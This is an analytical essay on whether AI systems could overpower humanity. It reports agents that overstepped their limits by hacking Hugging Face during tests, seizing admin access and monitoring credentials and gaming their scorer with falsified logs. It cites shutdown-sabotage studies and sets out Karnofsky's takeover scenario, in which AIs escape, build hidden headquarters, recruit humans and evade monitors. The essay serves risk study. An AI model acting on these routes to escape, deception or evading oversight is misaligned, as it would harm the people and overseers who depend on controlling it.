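Hugging Face, the victim, acted before OpenAI did. According to SecurityBrief UK, it detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. It closed the routes the attacker had used, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen login details, all without knowing whose AI was attacking it. OpenAI first noticed a problem eleven days after its agents had got back onto the internet, and that alert concerned a later attack on its own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

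The attack had also faded before Hugging Face locked the agents out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the inquiry identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed these agents but do not know what it was. Nobody therefore knows how much harder it would have been to lock out the full group.

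Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could stop the test, cut the network connections and lock away the model because the agents ran on its own machines. It would not have this advantage against an AI running elsewhere. The agents had tried to keep their access, and OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created. They had also stored tools and stolen data on outside services. But neither report describes an agent copying the model itself to an outside machine. That would have been far more serious, because the model could have kept running after OpenAI shut down its own copies.

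Even with these advantages, OpenAI struggled to remove the threat for good. When it rebuilt the internal system on 6 July, it wiped the agents' messages, but the research model had been trained while the earlier message board was in use, and agents had a new board running within three days. On 19 July, in a separate test, a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all versions of the research model's family by 23 July, but it then found one more on its own premises and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

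On 19 July, less than three hours after the alert, agents also obtained login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not say that the agents used these details to interfere with the tool. If they had disabled the tool before it raised the alert, the discovery might have come even later.

### How far the case generalises

Earlier events in OpenAI's own report make the behaviour behind the breach look less rare than the company suggests. OpenAI calls the breach an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But two agents had already gone looking, without permission, for things they needed for tasks unrelated to hacking. The agent that left the first message in May was missing a file about proteins. A few days before, another had attacked the same internal system because it could not open the documents for a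 spreadsheet task.

Training had sometimes rewarded this. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there. The training system marked the task as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such out-of-bounds probing increased over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model. Even without ambition, a system rewarded whenever it completes a task will tend to learn whatever achieves that, including things its developers would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

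Other developers have had incidents too. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major companies acted against their users' intentions, left a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

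Incident counts alone don't show how often AI systems act without permission, because nobody knows how many runs passed without an incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did count its runs. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs included at least one. That figure applies to one set of tests, and ordinary use could be much safer, or more dangerous where agents have more access.

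After the breach, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use, instead of the bare instructions it gives research models. In some preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This supports the criticism that tests with the safeguards removed exaggerate how badly models behave in use. But the agents in July already had an instruction to use only the specified flaw, and they spent days trying to get round it. Better instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but this result comes from the company whose product it favours, and it does not show how the model would act if the instructions and the task conflicted more sharply.

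The same dispute arose over a 2025 experiment on whether models allow people to switch them off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple problems to solve and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sabotaged the shutdown, up to 97% of the time in one condition. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous, since a model could reasonably think that finishing the problems came first. The models they tested complied when told plainly that the shutdown took priority. Palisade replied with clearer instructions of its own, which reduced the sabotage, but some models still resisted. Models also resisted more when the wording suggested that shutdown threatened their survival.

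The agents in the Hugging Face case often acted against their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their own run, because the results would help the others cheat. One had a large budget left and gave it up after others pressed it, reasoning that its own chances were already close to nothing. A simpler explanation than a survival instinct, and one that also covers the models that resisted shutdown, is that models continued when continuing helped with the task, and some stopped when stopping helped more. This kind of resistance to shutdown is still dangerous, but it may depend heavily on what the model is trying to finish.

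### Why this was not a bid for power

The agents gained a good deal of power over Hugging Face's systems. Some sought access because it was generally useful, which is a small, real example of instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the inquiry classified, 66 showed a broad interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or login details.

The agents' use of this access is evidence against any larger ambition. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work sent others to check whether Hugging Face's machines might lead to the target of its own test. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, though that may only be because its run ended soon afterwards. Another agent could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to. After the lockout, one agent that was still running assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it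 to recover, whereas an AI trying to secure lasting control would have treated the loss of access as a defeat.

None of this required a long-term plan. Each agent had a limited budget and a task to finish within it, so it had nothing to gain from waiting until it was stronger. The timing argument predicts that such a system will act early. The episode is therefore consistent with the argument but doesn't support it, because what little restraint the agents showed had nothing to do with fear of what people would do to them.

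The inquiry did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at a narrow range of dates, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a forum copy of the findings, wanted investigators to have the kind of access that official accident investigators have.

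People know about these agents because they acted. A misaligned AI that had decided to wait would have done its assigned work and left other companies alone, so it would not be on METR's list. The list therefore can't show that no AI is waiting, no matter how long or short it is.

The records contain some indirect evidence that these particular models would probably be bad at keeping a secret for many years. The agents wrote their schemes out in their reasoning, where OpenAI could read them. At least a fifth of the agents were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified entries, but nearly all of this was meant for the imagined scorer. The investigators found little reasoning about how to deceive people.

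This evidence is weakened by the fact that the investigators could not read most of the material themselves. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and many of the records ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch any of them lying, but say they might not have noticed if one had lied.

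## Whether many human-level AIs could overpower humanity

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers lost access within three days. Overpowering humanity would be far harder, and there is a good case that human-level AIs could not do it. No single person has conquered the world, and a human-level AI is only about as capable as one. If this argument is right, weaker AIs might attempt takeover, but only a superintelligence could succeed.

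### Why one clever mind is not enough

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, attributes human dominance over other animals to accumulated knowledge and cooperation. She rejects the common explanation that it comes from individual intelligence, from which people often infer that anything more intelligent than a person would dominate people in the same way. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from discoveries that other people made, shared and accumulated, and from banks, messaging and other means of working with strangers that Alice lacked.

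The Manhattan Project employed about a hundred thousand people and took several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician, working on it. Grace concludes that nobody should expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a project of that size.

She also doubts that intelligence reliably beats other advantages, such as money, allies and a reputation for honesty. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 apparently earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is far too little to give them world power. These comparisons are better evidence about modest differences between people than about an AI far more intelligent than any person, but they count heavily against the idea that a lone AI of human or slightly superhuman ability could overpower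 humanity.

These arguments apply much less to a large number of AIs, because on Grace's account power comes mainly from large, organised groups. She writes that whether AIs could take over probably depends on how much thinking they do in total. They probably couldn't if together they were slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they were as capable as a million modern civilisations. Her best guess is also that AIs would absorb humanity's stored knowledge more easily than people do, and would coordinate better.

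### What the chess and chimpanzee analogies leave out

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses two analogies to argue that superior intelligence confers power. If all the world's chimpanzees united against humans, humans would win, even with equal numbers and despite the chimpanzees' greater physical strength. Someone playing chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can't predict his moves but can predict that he will win. Similarly, people may have good reason to expect that a superintelligence would defeat them even if they can't say how.

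The chimpanzee analogy leaves out that humans would win by using rifles and radios, which took thousands of years of shared learning to produce. A few people without tools or knowledge might do badly against the same chimpanzees. Humans also build AIs and might be able to switch them off, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over humans.

Both players in chess start with the same pieces, but a newly built AI starts with very little. It owns nothing, has no legal rights, and runs on somebody else's machines. Even a grandmaster cannot win with only a king left. AISafety.info acknowledges that the chess analogy works only where there are many complex strategies to search through, but argues that the real world is complex enough. Complexity does not always favour the better thinker, however. Grace points out that some systems, such as the weather, are so chaotic that even a brilliant forecaster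 cannot predict them far ahead.

The analogies make it plausible that a much better mind could overcome some material disadvantage, but they don't show how large a one. They also don't apply to AIs that only match people in ability but are very numerous.

### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known argument that many human-level AIs could overpower humanity. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, leaves aside why AIs would turn on people. It assumes that they have human-like ability in research and planning and that they coordinate to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

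Karnofsky argues that whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computing power to run many copies of it, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. He estimates several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

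The copies then earn money. Each might be as skilled as a highly paid scientist, software engineer or financial trader, and they can use their earnings to buy or rent hardware to run more copies. Some also look for ways to run AI more efficiently, which further increases the number of copies. Karnofsky thinks there could quickly be billions of them.

People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs need somewhere that people can't easily shut down, which he calls an "AI headquarters". They could use money, threats, lies or honest promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Or they could hack the company that runs them and make it look as though they were hard at work for it. Most of the AIs behave well until they are ready, much as a discontented population avoids an uprising until it sees a real chance of success.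 The AIs use the headquarters to design weapons, build or take over robots, and infiltrate other computers. Eventually AIs around the world act together.

This scenario does not require superhuman intelligence. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, about as large as Earth's, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He says people would be right to worry about them, and so should also worry about a similar number of AIs without bodies.

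He also does not think that people would be safe if they ran only a few human-level AIs. Most of the world's computers would then be idle or doing other work, and one escaped AI could use them to copy itself with little competition. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

### How many copies there could be

Karnofsky's number comes from a single division. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second:

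10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 317 million years of running one copy, or one year of running 317 million copies. He adapted both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on the computing power that human-level AI might need, and either could be wrong by a factor of ten or much more.

Language models allow a different calculation. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let *N* be the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model, and let *D* be the number of tokens in its training data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, and producing one token afterwards takes about 2*N*. The computing power that trained the model can therefore produce

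6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. If *D* is 15 trillion, the result is 45 trillion tokens. If one worker needs 10 tokens a second, which is close to the speed of human thought, the tokens would last that worker 4.5 trillion seconds, or about 143,000 years. So the same computing power would support about 143,000 workers for a year, compared with Karnofsky's 317 million.

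The two results differ by a factor of about 2,200, entirely because the methods assume different amounts of training. At 10 tokens a second, Karnofsky's 10¹⁶ seconds are 10¹⁷ tokens. For 3*D* to be that large, *D* would have to be about 33 quadrillion tokens, which is 2,200 times 15 trillion. His inputs therefore imply that a human-level AI needs far more training than the language model in the second calculation. Oddly, the more training a human-level AI needs, the more copies its maker can run afterwards.

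Karnofsky's training run would also be enormous, at 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 analysis from a research institute that tracks AI, estimated that the hardware OpenAI used to run its models could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day. At that rate, the training run would take about 270 years. One reader of the essay objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for the training while it was speculative would probably pay as much again once it had worked, and that computing would keep getting cheaper.

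The smaller figure, 143,000 years of continuous running, also needs adjusting. An AI can work all year without sleep, so those years equal about 630,000 human working years of 2,000 hours. If training took three months, the same chips could run about 570,000 copies at once over the next three months. But an AI's token may accomplish less than a comparable amount of human thinking. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or roughly 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work. At those rates, the estimate of 143,000 workers falls to between 5,000 and 51,000.

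A company can also use far more hardware than it needed for one training run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person's thinking amounts to 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, that output would equal 80 million workers. An estimate based on software tasks gives only 2.4 to 24 million, and Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million. It stressed that the comparison covered only tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million people.

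Other estimates vary just as widely. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each writing 10 words a second. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, guesses how many copies of GPT-5 were running in August 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts how many copies a leading company could run by the end of 2027, although it expects them to be superintelligent by then. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises the most recent estimate, which dates from 2 October 2026 and covers all the world's hardware.

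| Source of estimate | What it covers | AIs at once |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Training computation for a human-level AI, spread over a year | About 300 million |
| Token method | Training computation for a language model, spread over a year | About 143,000 |
| If Anyone Builds It | Copies of GPT-5 running in August 2025 | About 200,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's hardware for running models | About 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) |
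| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing power, end of 2027 | About 1 million, at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Memory chips shipped worldwide through 2027, running leading models | 33 to 171 million |

The entries in the table measure different things, and most are estimates of capacity rather than counts of actual agents. Still, they support Karnofsky's premise that AIs could be very numerous soon after they reached human level. Epoch AI puts the worldwide figure in the billions for efficient open models, which anyone can download. But Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions now looks closer to the capacity of the whole world than to that of one company. A company with a tenth of the hardware in the latest estimate could run about 3 to 17 million agents on leading models. AIs belonging to many owners would have to cooperate to reach the numbers in Karnofsky's argument.

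### Whether AIs could pay for their own growth

Karnofsky's AI population grows from millions to billions by earning money, and this step is less secure than the first. Grace observes that people own AI systems and would normally keep what they earned. An AI that did excellent work for a company would make the company richer but gain little power itself. To build its own wealth, it would have to steal or trade secretly through human allies.

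AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a billionaire anonymously and didn't need to be human to do it. The example shows that acquiring great wealth doesn't require a public identity or a body. It is weaker evidence that an AI could turn such wealth into power, because Nakamoto appears to have left nearly all of it unspent.

Competition would also limit what the AIs could earn. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that an hour of debugging by a programmer cost $50 to $100, while GPT-5 could do the same work, when it was able to, for $1 to $10. An AI that nobody else could rent might charge close to the human price and keep the difference. But once every company can rent a similar model, including obedient copies of the rebel AIs, customers will pay only a little more than the computing costs. The price the rebels could charge would also keep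 falling. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

Escaped AIs would earn the most if they could do something other AIs could not, or if people had kept human-level AI scarce. Karnofsky's warning about "dry tinder" is persuasive because scarcity raises both the price of the work and the amount of hardware available to an escaped AI. But the number of AIs can grow rapidly without rebel earnings. Companies are already paying for that growth, and in the scenario Karnofsky thinks most likely, people create most of the AIs because doing so is profitable. The AIs then have to gain control of the machines they already run on.

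### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky's conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that AIs coordinate. Two copies of a program have the same abilities but may have different aims. If a developer trains an AI to make whichever company it works for as rich as possible, copies at two rival companies would be opponents. If its goal is instead to fill the world with paperclips, all the copies have the same goal and it doesn't matter which of them survives.

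A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum made the related point that even a small difference between AIs' goals might destroy their cooperation if they pursued those goals without limit. Karnofsky answered that nobody knows whether AIs would share many goals, or would find it easier to coordinate with one another than with people. He thought both reasonably likely if developers built them all in very similar ways. He also said that the question was outside the scope of his essay, which asks only what would happen if AIs aimed to defeat humanity. That is a fair way to divide the problem, but it means the essay's conclusion depends on AIs having that aim, which they may not.

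The breach at Hugging Face is evidence that copies of closely related models can cooperate without anyone telling them to. But those agents all came from one developer, cooperating helped with tasks they shared, and few of them had much to lose. In a rebellion, each copy would have to risk deletion or retraining for a result it might never see.

#### Trust and surveillance

Karnofsky suggests that AIs could communicate by opening email accounts and writing to one another. An overseer could read those emails, or open an account and pose as a rebellious AI. An AI invited to rebel would have to consider that the invitation might be a test.

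Techniques that make it easier for AIs to verify one another's intentions should also make it easier for people to detect misaligned AIs. Some writers expect AIs to coordinate better than humans because they could inspect one another's code and confirm that a promise was sincere, but the company that owns the AIs may be able to use the same method to find rebels. Detection could still fail, because an AI might understand such evidence better than people do, or might get access to systems that its overseers can't inspect.

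Being able to read the messages is also not enough. Many of the agents' messages in July were on OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI did not stop the tests until the 19th. With millions of agents, only other AIs could read all the messages. A monitor that is a copy of the model it monitors may share the rebels' aims. A company can reduce this risk by using another developer's model, or a weaker one that it has better reason to trust, although a weaker monitor will miss more.

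Copies of an AI might be able to coordinate without exchanging messages. If they run the same program, each could work out what the others would decide and act on a public signal, such as the outbreak of a war. But this works best when their circumstances are identical. A copy that writes advertisements and one that manages a warehouse have seen different things, so each would have to act without being sure that the other had reached the same conclusion.

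Larger numbers also make a conspiracy harder to keep secret. If a million copies know of the plan and each independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of revealing it, the plan has about a 0.005% chance of staying secret. Copies that think alike may all keep quiet, and none of the agents in July tried to alert a person. But the hundreds of millions of AIs that make Karnofsky's population so powerful would have to keep the secret in a vast range of circumstances, under constant testing, until they were ready to act.

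### Whether rivals' AIs would combine

Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among AIs held by many companies and governments would not protect humans if those AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them. The outcome would then depend on "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans".

That comparison assumes all the AIs are on the same side. If some stay loyal, the rebels should be compared with people and the loyal AIs together. Suppose there are 100 million human-level AIs and 30 million rebel. People would still have 70 million on their side, as well as the armies, the courts and most of the hardware. If 95 million rebelled, people would have only 5 million left and might not know which ones to trust.

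Ownership of AI is spread fairly widely for now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, but that the top companies may capture a much larger share within a few years. Separate ownership also gives less protection if most customers rent the same few models, because a flaw in one model's training exposes every company that uses it.

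AIs with different goals might still form a coalition, as human groups do when they expect to share the gains. They would have to agree on how to divide the world and trust each other to keep the agreement after overpowering humanity. An AI that doubted its partners might do better to report them, especially if people offered a reward it expected to receive. That expectation would depend partly on whether people had kept earlier promises to AIs, so companies that want AIs to report each other have a reason to start keeping their word while the stakes are low.

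The forum reader who doubted that AIs would cooperate also suggested that fierce competition between them at an early stage might give people time to react. But he compared people in such a war to animals during human wars. Some animals may benefit from the fighting, but humans still hold most of the power afterwards.

### Slave revolts, conquests and corporations

Historical precedents are only partial evidence about whether a large population of AI workers would win a revolt, and they support both answers. Most slave revolts failed. Slave owners were armed, expected rebellion, and took precautions against it. The major exception was the Haitian Revolution, in which enslaved people far outnumbered their owners. The conquest of Mexico suggests that a small force can also win, since Hernán Cortés landed with only a few hundred soldiers. But he had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox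 killed a large part of the population he was fighting.

AI workers would be worse placed than enslaved people in some respects. They have no bodies to seize a building with, their owners can sometimes read their reasoning, and a company can retrain them or restore an earlier version. They would be much better placed in other respects, because they could copy themselves in minutes and would run their owners' communications and accounts. These differences are too large for the success rate of human revolts to be a useful guide to AIs' chances. But past revolts do suggest that having allies and facing divided defenders can matter as much as numbers, which supports Karnofsky's emphasis on recruiting people.

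Grace compares superhuman AI to corporations, which can do far more than any individual, pursue goals that differ from society's, and seek power. The usual argument that superhuman AI would be fatal seems to apply to corporations too, but they have not destroyed the world. She takes this as a sign that the argument is missing something. The difference may be that corporations consist of people, who don't want the world to end and may refuse an order. If so, the comparison is reassuring only as long as corporations need human staff. A corporation whose workers were all copies of one misaligned AI would have an ordinary company's abilities without the employees who might refuse to cooperate.

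### Whether governments would stand by

The AIs in Karnofsky's story need time to build up their headquarters. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could use them to stop the takeover early. Civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs, he says, yet people go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance to coordinate and win. A forum reader argued that people who saw an AI takeover coming could begin fighting just as suddenly. Almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so would have a reason to resist it, whereas the population is divided in a civil war. The reader made this argument tentatively, because humanity's record of cooperation on global problems is far from perfect.

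Governments would probably be involved long before any rebellion. The United States and China already compete over advanced chips. If either learned that a company in the other country had millions of human-level AI workers, it would be alarmed and might try to steal the model, sabotage the data centres or even bomb them. The company's own government might put the project under military control. These possible responses make a long period of quiet growth less likely than the essay suggests.

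But the same rivalry could help the AIs by leading governments to build a headquarters for them. To protect its AI from a rival, a government might house it in fortified sites with their own power supply and keep outsiders away. It might also put the AI to work on weapons. Each government might refuse to switch off its AIs while the other's were still running, even after signs of trouble. Karnofsky's own scenario assumes less help from governments. He thinks people would hesitate to attack a headquarters that could do great damage in return, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today, especially if they were unsure how dangerous it was.

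Governments are therefore unlikely to be passive, but they may act against each other instead of against the AIs. Karnofsky's argument is strongest if the AIs are united and people are divided. If the reverse is true, human-level AIs could do terrible harm but would probably lose, because they would start with almost no territory or weapons of their own and would depend on people for factories and repairs.

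### How long AIs would stay at human level

A common objection to focusing on human-level AIs is that they would not stay at that level for long. Humans were just the first apes clever enough to develop writing, and there is no obvious reason for the methods that brought AI to human level to stop working there. Millions of human-level AIs could also work on improving AI, and their successors could do so faster.

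Some evidence suggests rapid progress on the necessary skills. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing research is much easier than deciding what to research, so this does not show that AIs can advance the field by themselves.

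Grace is unconvinced that a feedback loop must be fast, because technology has helped people improve technology for centuries without an explosion. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell adds that even millions of virtual researchers might make slower progress than one would expect from their number, because someone has to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme cases of runaway improvement may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

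Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat the number of copies as a side issue. If Anyone Builds It accepts that the first AIs able to take over might need a million copies to do it, but expects them to have that many almost immediately. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that one copy of an AI will ever be much like one person, and they expect the decisive advantage to come from better thinking rather than more of it.

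If they are right, people may never find out whether AIs that stayed at human level could win. Suppose an attempt takes two years and the AIs keep improving during it. Human-level AIs might begin it by hiding copies of themselves and recruiting allies, and a superintelligence might finish it. The claim that only a superintelligence can succeed would then be true, but people would have needed to stop the attempt while the AIs were still at human level.

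Human-level AIs might be wary of this plan, since their smarter successors might not share their goals. People's own AIs would also be improving, and those that remained loyal could help with the defence. A short human-level stage therefore does not make defeat certain, but it leaves people much less time between the first AIs able to begin a takeover and the first able to complete one.

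## Whether superhuman ability in a few fields would be enough

The AIs in Karnofsky's argument are about as capable as people at most things, and if they win, it is because there are so many of them. Sotala's argument about crucial capabilities instead concerns an AI that is far better than any person at two or three things and mediocre at the rest.

Sotala reasons that superintelligence is frightening because people assume it would have every ability that a takeover requires. It would presumably also have abilities that contribute nothing to a takeover, such as writing better sonnets than anyone alive. Removing all of these would leave an AI that is just as dangerous but no longer meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Sotala uses the same reasoning to answer critics who dismiss superintelligence because intelligence is not a single quantity. An AI would only have to surpass people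 in the kinds of intelligence that determine whether a takeover succeeds.

He does not claim to know which abilities those are. He examines three that could do enormous damage (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) and assumes there are others.

The logic seems sound, but it doesn't establish how many abilities an AI would need. *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, a forum essay, makes a similar argument by treating takeover as a game in which an AI needs only enough skill to beat its human opponents. According to the essay, the AI would have to use a model of how the real world works to form a plan that leads to the world it wants, and then carry out the plan. That already requires a broad set of skills. A chess program can beat everyone with no ability outside chess because its opponents may only move chess pieces, but in a contest for power, people can cut a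 cable, pass a law or bomb a building. An AI that excelled in three fields and was foolish in all others would be vulnerable to any response outside those three, so it would probably also need roughly human judgement about a wide range of things.

Sotala's point that the dangerous level of ability depends on the world's defences applies in all three fields. For example, an AI may fail to hack a bank that repairs flaws within hours, but use the same skill to shut down a hospital that has not updated its software for years.

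A powerful position can make up entirely for a lack of ability, as it does for the person in Sotala's example who controls a nuclear arsenal. That person is powerful because they hold an office and because officers would carry out an order to launch. An AI without such an office would have to compensate with skill.

### Cyberattack

The best public measurements of AI hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes tests of an Anthropic model on The Last Ones, a network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and all 32 in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How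 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded twice as often and also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, for the first time.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
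| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first two networks were easy targets because the models started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI therefore spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. The builders gave it stronger protection and planted no route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models found their own routes every time they completed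 a run. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

This is a much stronger result than those from the spring, but the test still fell well short of an attack on a defended organisation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its limits. Automatic protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of the network's own protections. A setup mistake also let the models skip the intended first step of breaking into machines on the edge of the network and reach internal systems directly. All the successes were against the same small network, Zero Energy. Twelve out of twelve is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network, but Zero Energy is only one example of a hardened network.

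Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he pointed out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. An AI can choose poorly defended victims if it is looking for money, computing power or somewhere to hide, but not if it is trying to disarm a government.

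### Persuasion

AI is already more persuasive than expert humans in short written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant discussed a British political question by text with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after.

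The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

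The AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims moved opinion more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. So AI can already be superhuman at persuasion in one setting without understanding people any better than a good debater does.

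The effects faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

A lasting shift of two points could still decide a close election if an AI reached enough voters. The conversations typically took 14 minutes, so talking to 30 million people would take seven million hours, which a million copies could do in seven hours. Getting 30 million people to take part would be much harder, since the experiments used paid volunteers and most voters would rather do other things. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Other parties would also have AI.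 Even after a clear victory, the winner would still face courts, opponents, foreign governments and another election.

A takeover might instead depend on persuading a few people with access to something important. The experiments are a poor guide to this because they involved strangers and low stakes. An engineer who might go to prison for helping an AI has far more reason to refuse than someone deciding what to do with a pound. The AI could ask many people. If it approached 200 and each had an independent 1% chance of agreeing, it would have an 87% chance of recruiting at least one, but nearly 200 people would be able to report it.

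### Biology

In biology, the gap between test scores and practical results is especially clear. By 2025, language models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. To test whether this helped beginners in a real laboratory, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In the AI group, 5.2% completed a set of core tasks relevant to dangerous biology, the study's main outcome, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

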